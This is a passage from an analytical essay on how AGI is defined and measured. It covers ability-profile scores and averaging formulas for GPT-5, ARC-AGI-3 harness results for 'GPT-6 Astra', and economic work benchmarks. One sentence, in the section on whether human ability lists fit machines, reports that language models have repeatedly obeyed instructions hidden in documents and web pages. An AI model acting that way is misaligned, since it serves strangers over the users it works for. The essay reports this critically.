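(9×13 + 10×12 + 10×13 + 7×14 + 4×12 + 0×7 + 4×7 + 4×8 + 6×8 + 3×6) / 10 = 63.9%

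GPT-5's score therefore rises by about seven points under a scheme that was supposed to be tougher on it. A model with no memory storage loses 7 points instead of 10, and the combined weight of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning rises from 40% to 52%. These four abilities correlate closely with the general factor in people, and they are also what GPT-5 is best at. Reynolds says elsewhere in the paper that his weighting rewards memory storage, but it gives that ability less weight.

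He relies on a second set of measures to detect the missing memory. One tests whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists when conditions change, and another tests whether it corrects its mistakes after feedback. The third measures durable learning. Examiners teach the system something new and test it immediately, then again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, with no tools and no record of the earlier conversation. If the system scored 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it would have kept three quarters, a half and a quarter of what it learned, for a durable-learning score of 0.5.

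Reynolds multiplies the three results together and takes the cube root. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.54, well below its average of 0.67, and a system that retains nothing gets practically zero. If GPT-5's lack of memory showed up in these tests too, its 64% would appear next to a stability score near zero. Reynolds wants regulators to look at both numbers. He has not yet run the tests on any real system, but he says it would count against his theory if two systems with similar totals and very different stability did equally well in use over the next six months.

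The same arithmetic can replace the total itself. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. By that rule GPT-5 has made no progress towards AGI at all, and neither had GPT-4. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between this and the plain average. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores:

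M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula is defined as the geometric mean, and far below 0 it approaches the lowest score. Fourati plots M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 and takes the average height of the curve:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati's figure for GPT-5 falls from 58% at p = 1, one point above the published total, to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −0.5. The 16% should be zero, but he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working, and the result depends on which number he picks. A number a thousand times larger would have doubled the 16%, and one a million times smaller would have cut it to 4%. GPT-5's final score of 24% is less sensitive to this choice, since with a true zero it would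 be about 22%.

It would change a lot if GPT-5 had earned just one point out of ten for memory storage, perhaps by recalling that address.

| Rule | Memory storage at 0 | Memory storage at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57% | 58% |
| Reynolds's weights | 64% | 65% |
| Fourati's coherence score | 24% | about 48% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

Raising the memory score from 0 to 1 doubles Fourati's overall score, so that one zero accounts for most of the gap between his 24% and the plain average. He makes a similar change himself, raising memory storage to 30% in an imaginary successor to GPT-5, and takes the large improvement as evidence that weaknesses hold the whole system back. But the formula would produce that improvement whether or not memory held anything back. Under this formula, an examiner's choice between 0 and 1 on a single ability also determines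 whether the system is rated a quarter or half of the way to AGI.

The stricter rules also depend on how finely the list is divided, so regrouping the abilities can change GPT-5's score without any change in the model. In the version of CHC theory that Reynolds uses, storing and retrieving long-term memories are one broad ability. If we merge them, GPT-5 gets 2 out of 10 for the combined ability, the plain average of the nine scores becomes 61%, and the geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%. If we instead merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, on the grounds that a model learns all three from text, the plain average falls to 47%.

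The geometric mean gives some very odd results when it is applied to the parts of a single ability. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and none for culture. Fourati calculates that its general knowledge score is 80% with a plain average and about 6% with a geometric mean. Few of us would give a score as low as 6% to a person who knew the other four subjects well but nothing about culture.

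Fourati argues against letting strengths make up for weaknesses, because human abilities depend on one another and a machine can be limited by its weakest part. An engine can't run without a fuel pump, for example. But some systems still mostly work with a part missing, as a hospital does without an eye clinic. The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, is harder to judge. After brain surgery in 1953 he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. He could hold a conversation and solve a crossword, but he needed looking after for the rest of his life. Whether his abilities made up for his amnesia depended on what he was trying to do.

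How much a missing ability matters in an AI system also depends on the job. Missing memory hardly matters for translating a short contract, but it matters enormously for running an office for a year. No formula can settle how much it matters without some assumption about the tasks. Fourati compares GPT-5's scores of 24% and 58% with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on it, which is closer to the 24%. But percentages on different tests have no common scale. Easier puzzles would have raised the benchmark scores and removed this agreement without any change in GPT-5.

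### Tools that stand in for memory

Because so much can depend on a single score of zero, it matters whether that score is fair. A chatbot that can't form new memories can still consult a long record of the conversation, or save notes to a file and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think the workarounds create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading a huge record is slow, takes a lot of computation, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They make a similar argument about search engines, which can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts.

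Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of memory. They ask how well a system keeps track of information over time and ignore how it does so, because the division between short-term and long-term memory may be unique to human brains. Under their rules, a chatbot with a good filing system could do well on memory. But they acknowledge that a history test taken with a search engine measures the ability to search. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools.

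Reynolds proposes an experiment to distinguish useful support from a contortion. Examiners test a system with its tools, then with damaged tools (such as a search database with 30% of its entries missing or wrong), and then with no tools. A small drop in its score, such as from 80% to 70% and then 65%, means the tools were adding to an ability the system already had, while a large drop, such as from 80% to 45% and then 20%, means they were replacing an ability it lacked.

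Taking away a system's tools, as Reynolds suggests, is a sensible way to find out how much it depends on them, but it seems too strict as a test of intelligence. An accountant who lost her spreadsheets and her clients' files would also do her job badly, but that wouldn't mean she had never been able to do accounts. Her clients care whether she will have the files tomorrow. Removing the tools makes sense for a researcher studying what a trained network lacks, but someone who wants to know what the deployed system will do should leave them in place, and may reasonably give it a higher score.

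### Are human abilities the right list?

All these calculations assume that a list of human abilities is the right thing to test. The main argument for this is that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. Psychologists have also spent a century refining the list, so it is less arbitrary than a set of tasks that a company finds convenient. The world is also built for people, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for example, would probably struggle with a job that has many steps.

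The list may leave out abilities that people take for granted and machines lack, because psychologists derived it using factor analysis. This method looks for differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, nearly every adult knows not to obey an order just because it appears in a letter addressed to someone else, so intelligence tests don't need to check this, and no factor corresponds to it. Yet language models have repeatedly followed instructions that strangers hid in documents and web pages.

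Another difficulty is that a test can measure one thing in people and something else in a machine. A psychologist asks someone to repeat a string of digits because she can infer from the result something about how that person copes with mental arithmetic or a complicated sentence. A language model can repeat thousands of digits that are still in its input, but we can infer much less from this about how it handles complicated problems. The unusual results on the hidden-token game, where models struggled with information they had been given, are another example. Burnell and colleagues recommend several differently designed tasks for each faculty, which should help, but scores on those tasks may still not correlate in machines as they do in people.

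Machines also have abilities that people don't. Some AI systems perceive their surroundings with laser scanners, and language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. For text, Burnell and colleagues require a system to understand it at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. Hendrycks and colleagues' list is meant to cover human abilities, but it includes some machine ones. Three of the ten points for visual processing are for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing, which a well-educated adult would find difficult without a camera. GPT-5 earned two of those three points.

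The lists are still useful despite these objections. If a profile shows that a system is strong in mathematics but has no lasting memory, a developer can see what to work on and a buyer can see what might go wrong, even if the list is incomplete. The objections are more damaging to the claim that a score of 100% marks the arrival of AGI, which holds only if the list is complete, the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in humans, and the weights are right.

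Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that different collections of tasks could change the results. Their examples are in English and assume a particular culture, and their test leaves out physical skills. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy, because they test general mental abilities and not the specialised knowledge that employers pay for. Two of GPT-5's missing points were for rhythm and musical judgement, and lacking those skills would make little difference to its usefulness at an accounting firm. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty on their list relates to performance on practical tasks.

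Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer and make new germs capable of causing a pandemic, one that can attack power grids and financial systems, and one that can carry out all of AI research by itself. They do not claim that the most important changes must wait for a full score. An AI could do a great deal of damage to a power grid, for example, while lacking the sense of rhythm that a full score requires.

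## Defining AGI by the ability to learn, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A list of abilities mostly records what a system can already do. François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, argued in 2019 that this is the wrong thing to measure, because intelligence is the ability to learn new skills quickly and from little practice. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as people do.

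### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning, including knowledge that its designers built in. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalising is difficult when the situations it must handle are unlike the ones it practised on. Without his weights and notation, the credit for learning one task is roughly

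difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in the range. If two pianists play equally well, the one who needed two years of lessons gets more credit than the one who needed ten.

Chollet distrusts scores on familiar tasks because developers can raise them with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In the extreme case, a programmer stores the answer to every question in an exam, and the program gets full marks without learning anything. A language model with a good mark is somewhere between this program and a student who has understood the subject, but we can't tell where from the mark.

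*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The doubt seems fair, since an elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still reason brilliantly about a case, and few of us would call her unintelligent. Chollet's definition covers one important part of what people mean by the word, the part that ordinary benchmarks measure worst.

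### Games without instructions

In Chollet's first test, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models began to solve the puzzles. ARC Prize later suspected that companies had, on purpose or not, trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned this code.

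The ARC Prize Foundation therefore built something less familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, only basic ideas such as objects that bump into each other. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept the other 110 private, which they made harder and deliberately different.

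A model gets more credit for finishing a level in fewer actions. If a fairly efficient human player needed h actions on a first attempt and the model needed a, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap on the reward for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

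This measures only part of what Chollet defined. It counts experience inside each game but not what the model learned beforehand. It also leaves out the model's thinking, since only moves in the game count as actions. A critic who counted a model's whole training as experience would rate its efficiency far lower.

### General over which tasks?

Chollet's definition refers to a range of tasks, and he accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and denies that it makes sense to call any system general without saying over what. He writes the claim as

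AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is how examiners score performance, and B is the budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools. If someone leaves out any of the last four, Majumdar regards the claim as undefined, which is worse than false because no evidence could bear on it.

Suppose one system scores 90 on every text task and 20 on every picture task, while another scores 60 on both. The first system averages 76 if four fifths of the tasks use text, but 34 if four fifths use pictures. Which system looks better therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and neither mix is the correct one.

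Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. If AGI means scoring at least 80 on at least three quarters of the tasks, the first system qualifies when 25% of the tasks use pictures and fails when 26% do. Its average drops by less than a point, from 72.5 to 71.8, so the abrupt change in status comes mostly from the pass mark. That doesn't show that AGI is undefined, just as the pass mark in a driving test doesn't show that good driving is undefined.

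His last result is that no procedure could correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This follows from a general limit on what computers can decide about programs. The same limit applies to certifying whether a program is a good spreadsheet, so engineers rely on testing samples.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks) propose giving up the term AGI. They recommend aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability.

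They argue first that human beings are not general. Evolution fitted us for a narrow set of tasks, and we don't notice the others because we can't do them. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him easily. We think he is good at chess because we compare him with other people, who are very bad at it.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others across all possible problems. A method that predicts 4 after 1, 2, 3 works well in our world, but we can imagine just as many worlds in which some other number comes next. A learner with limited resources should therefore specialise. Their last reason is a practical one. Examiners can measure how fast a system learns a new task, whereas a definition based on performance requires them to keep adding benchmarks.

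Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is correct, but hardly anyone who uses the word "general" means to deny it. The word means broad compared with the alternatives, over the range of things people want, as it did when Legg proposed the term. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. The theorem gives equal weight to every imaginable world, including those where the past is no guide to the future, and people don't need a machine that works in those worlds.

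The proposed replacement has the same difficulty as the original, because someone has to decide what counts as "anything important", just as someone has to choose the tasks for AGI. It also sets a much higher standard. A system that learned to match people at everything without exceeding them at anything would fail, yet we would still want a word for it.

Majumdar's argument is harder to dismiss, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the one he draws. Ordinary speakers can leave the tasks and the budget unstated as long as they roughly agree on them. When they disagree, as with Astra, anyone who announces AGI ought to state both.

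### Two scores for one model

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores come from the same private games and scoring rule, but they differ in what Majumdar would call the budget. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the 62.7% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. It points out that many reports had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

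OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could still see a record of its past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise a long conversation instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

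ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, the provider adapter, also keeps the reasoning and condenses long conversations. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the whole difference in score between the harnesses to the reasoning that Astra could keep. That is probably too simple, because even with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. If the model had little reasoning to keep at that setting, condensing long conversations must have helped a great deal.

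ARC Prize set stricter conditions because it wants to compare companies' models on equal terms and believes a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It had also seen a harness contribute too much to a model's score. Researchers it hired built a harness around three of the public games. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on another game, but left it at 0% on yet another. ARC Prize concluded that a score achieved with a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

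This worry applies much less to the adapter, because it contains no strategy for the games. Astra had to work out their rules for itself or rely on what it had learned in training. According to TNW, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science describes it as inaccessible to rival developers. So of the two scores that ARC Prize now publishes, 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can learn when its memory works normally, and it is closer to what a customer gets. The lower score is better for comparing models, and it also shows that Astra performs worse when it has to keep its own notes.

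Even 62.7% may be above the human average. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule does imply that an average player would score well below 100%.

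With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, but says this proved true only of brute-force methods. Astra cost far more than the testers, however. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received about $13 a game plus a small bonus.

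Other models have also scored very well with the right software. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with an official score of about 30%, though Strands Agents measured the higher score itself. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program to predict how a game behaves, plans with it, and checks each prediction against what happens. Without the checks, a model wrongly assumed it could reuse some energy stations and continued for 42 actions after the first sign of a problem. With the checks, the system was about as efficient as people on the public games. ARC Prize distrusts results on those games because a designer can study them beforehand. Still, if the right software can bring a weaker model close to Astra's score, it is hard to treat that score as marking the arrival of AGI.

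### Who says Astra is AGI, and by what definition

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to assess Astra against every well-known test of general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then goes through proposals from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed abilities.

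The comparison is also a warning against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it, so admirers of Astra can't credit it with the discovery.

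One of the listed tests is a set of ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up for a bet in 2024. The tasks include mastering almost any new video game within hours, converting mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra may meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. That is far short of eight, but hardly any human could do eight either, so the test is useful for confirming AGI but poor at ruling it out.

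Brockman told reporters at the launch that he personally thought "we're there". His standard seems to be breadth of useful performance. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him predicting, some months before Astra, that AGI would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer. Astra's results don't obviously meet this standard. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating a process with several steps. Those tasks may be harder than typical office work, so the scores are not decisive, but they are weak support for a claim about almost any task. Huxiu reports that Brockman also described AGI as more of a guiding idea for the company's mission.

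Huang's standard for AGI, as far as he has given one, is commercial. Earlier in 2026 he said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app's popularity soon faded. He added that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* dates his claim that AGI existed to March. If AGI had arrived by March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, so Huang has either changed his standard or uses the term loosely. In his September post he also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 units of Nvidia's hardware.

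Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would date AGI earlier still. He considers a system general if people can ask it to do an open-ended variety of things, even if it does them badly. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already met that standard, so he considers Astra a better AGI, not the first. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that a model must learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word, so it gains other abilities along with language. Language is more separate from other abilities in people, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

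Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, uses a definition close to Chollet's but also counts the training. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than we do after reading far less. Astra could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 in half the moves without getting any closer to this standard, which most of its designers weren't trying to meet.

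Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI, has long stressed open-ended learning and the ability to solve problems in any field. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a system that matched people would also do nothing they couldn't. His case therefore depends on the claim about creativity, which a game with a fixed goal hardly tests.

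In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published early in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They accuse their opponents of redefining the term as success on benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 is also a benchmark, but its designers made it to test this kind of flexibility, so the three writers' objection has less force against a high score on it than against a high mark in an exam.

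ARC Prize itself refuses to call Astra AGI because its longer definition requires an AGI to be able to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra won. However, no finite set of tests could ever confirm that a system meets its definition. In practice, the foundation keeps building tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, and presumably it will accept that AGI exists when it can no longer find any.

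### Disagreements about facts and about words

Huxiu's commentator argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since nobody would still be arguing if it had. This doesn't follow, because even if Agüera y Arcas and Bach agreed about all of Astra's test results, training data and mistakes, they would still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Such agreement also wouldn't settle whether a billion-dollar app is enough, whether a machine without a body can qualify, or whether the fair comparison is with an average player or a very good one.

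Other parts of the dispute are factual. Brockman expects Astra's abilities to hold up across nearly all computer work, while Marcus sees no evidence that they hold up across the board. Researchers could test this by giving Astra and a group of office workers the same unfamiliar software, with no manual, and counting the mistakes.

It is also unclear how much of Astra's success comes from learning on the spot. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The foundation kept the private games unlike the public ones to make this harder, and it has reported no sign of such training in Astra. Testing Astra on new games in a different format would be a good check, particularly before any company could train a model on similar ones.

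Astra invented a compact notation to track objects and plan its moves, which impressed ARC Prize, but Huxiu's commentator points out that it discards the notation afterwards and can't build on it in later tasks. People usually get better at a type of puzzle with practice. If Astra played fifty new games in a row and needed as much exploration in the last as in the first, that would be a good reason not to call it AGI under Chollet's definition, but not under Agüera y Arcas's.

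## Defining AGI by the work it does or the money it makes

An employer may not care how an AI system learned its skills, or whether its abilities resemble a person's, as long as it does the work. Several definitions of AGI likewise leave out these questions and refer to jobs, profits or economic growth. People already measure these things, so such definitions look easier to apply than ones about minds. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly put one in a contract.

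### What the economic definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" means that equalling people is not enough, and "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that a worker has to direct at every step. Unlike DeepMind's levels, the charter does not exclude physical work.

It also doesn't specify how to count "most". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, effectively valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an interest in a large number. World output that year was roughly $115 trillion, and workers received a little over half of it as pay. If Anthropic's figure is right, knowledge work is about a third of all output, or about two thirds of all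 pay. Whether an AI that beat people at every kind of knowledge work but couldn't do physical work is AGI would then depend on whether we compare knowledge work with total output or total pay.

OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so a large collection of specialised programs might qualify as AGI together. But when OpenAI later explained who would decide that it had reached AGI, it wrote of "a highly autonomous system" (as quoted by VentureBeat), which suggests that one system must do everything.

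The profit test comes from an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the reported terms. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was a running total, not a yearly figure. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's board only had to determine, by a method Microsoft approved, that the AI could earn this amount, and that OpenAI did not have to earn it first.

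Profit is a poor guide to what an AI can do. Apple earns roughly $100 billion a year, mostly by selling phones and services for them. If two companies sold equally capable AI, competition would push down their prices, and both might miss the profit target even if a monopolist could have reached it with the same systems. AI companies are still far below the target. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but had an operating loss of $693 million, Mint reports, while OpenAI's losses grew.

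Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed economic growth as the real test. The Decoder gives his figure as 10% a year for the whole world. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Annual growth averaged less than 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, so AI could change the world as much as steam power did and still fail the test. Fast growth can also have other causes. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades without AGI.

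"Transformative AI" is also defined by a large effect, but without a required growth rate or any claim about minds. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Separate programs for designing drugs, materials and computer chips could together meet this definition, even if none of them could hold a conversation. An AI that matched people at everything would not meet it if governments banned its use.

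Other writers soon applied the term "transformative AI" to much smaller changes. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone therefore proposed three grades in a 2019 paper. "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one area of life, "transformative" AI changes most areas, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's definition matches only the highest grade. METR treats transformative AI as related to AGI, not as a definition of it. This seems right, because either could arrive without the other.

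### Can anyone check an economic definition in advance?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy suddenly, think that no definition of AGI can do what people want it to do. In an essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they argue that people care about AGI because they expect it to have enormous effects. A useful definition would therefore let us recognise AGI when a company builds it and know that those effects will follow. The Manhattan Project had a goal like this, because an atomic explosion was unmistakable and its political consequences came quickly.

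Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they rest on a system's effects, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests.

Definitions based on effects, such as the charter's, concern the right thing, but whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what people allow it to do. For example, medical researchers run experiments on patients. If we never let an AI do that on its own, it can't do their job, however capable it is. So the charter's definition describes a state of the world rather than a property of the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it a category error to test for such a state in a laboratory.

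Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system really understands, reasons or plans as people do. We can't easily observe this, and developers have repeatedly built programs that pass a test of it, such as Turing's, without the humanlike workings the test was supposed to detect. Even if we could observe it, we would learn little about the system's effects, because a jagged AI could transform an economy long before it resembled a person in every respect.

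Researchers can test a system's behaviour in advance, usually with benchmarks, but developers can then build systems that score well on them without being very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could confirm AGI only in retrospect, after the system had slowly spread into use and its effects on the world were clear.

They are plainly right about profits and growth, since no laboratory can measure next decade's GDP. The charter is a harder case, because "outperform" has another reading. We call a glass fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody has dropped it. Similarly, an AI outperforms radiologists if it would read the same scans better than they do. A law against using it would keep it out of hospitals but wouldn't make it worse at reading scans. On this reading there is no category error, and examiners can give people and machines the same sample of paid work before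 a system's release and compare the results. Employers do much the same when they ask an applicant to complete a typical task.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this reply and doubt that anyone could reproduce the messiness of real work convincingly enough. This objection is to the quality of the tests rather than to the idea of testing.

### Samples of paid work

OpenAI published a test of this kind, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American output, then picked the occupations in them with the highest total pay that mostly involve work at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average.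 Other members of the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

At the launch, judges rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the professional's on 38.8% of tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These percentages count ties in the AI's favour, so an AI that matched the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. For example, if 10% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the AI would score 55%.

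The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural plans, video games and product designs. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost about $630, although half took less than 12 hours. An AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as no worse than the freelancer's.

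The best system at the launch, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, raised the best score only to 3.75%.

GPT-5 therefore scored 38.8% on one sample of paid work, GDPval, and 1.7% on another, the Remote Labor Index, within about a month. This is partly because GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need the AI to produce a video or a three-dimensional model and check how it looks. The freelance projects are also longer and must succeed as a whole. Many failed because of faults such as a corrupted file or a video that stopped far too early. If every part of a project has to be right, and mistakes in one part don't affect the others, an AI that gets each part right 90%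 of the time completes 59% of projects with five parts but only 12% of those with twenty. In GDPval, by contrast, a judge can still prefer a flawed report if the professional's report is worse.

Neither benchmark measures "most economically valuable work", though the results aren't wrong. GDPval gives the AI a single, complete request, but much of a real job is finding out what somebody wants. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require discussion with the client. Both exclude physical work, such as plumbing and care work. To apply the charter's definition, someone would have to sample work from the whole economy and weight it by value, which is possible in principle.

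These scores also come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economic work, out of Astra's launch announcement and system card. The omission is odd for a launch at which OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly. OpenAI did publish results on other work tests, which again depend on the sample of tasks. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also more than doubled Sol's score of 18.1% on AutomationBench.

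Work samples therefore answer the category-error objection, and they can show before release that a system is strong at one kind of work and very poor at another. They don't show how much firms will use the system or what the economy will look like afterwards.

### When automated work becomes cheap

Even a perfect sample of today's work would go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor call people "a moving target", because automating a task makes it cheaper, and workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

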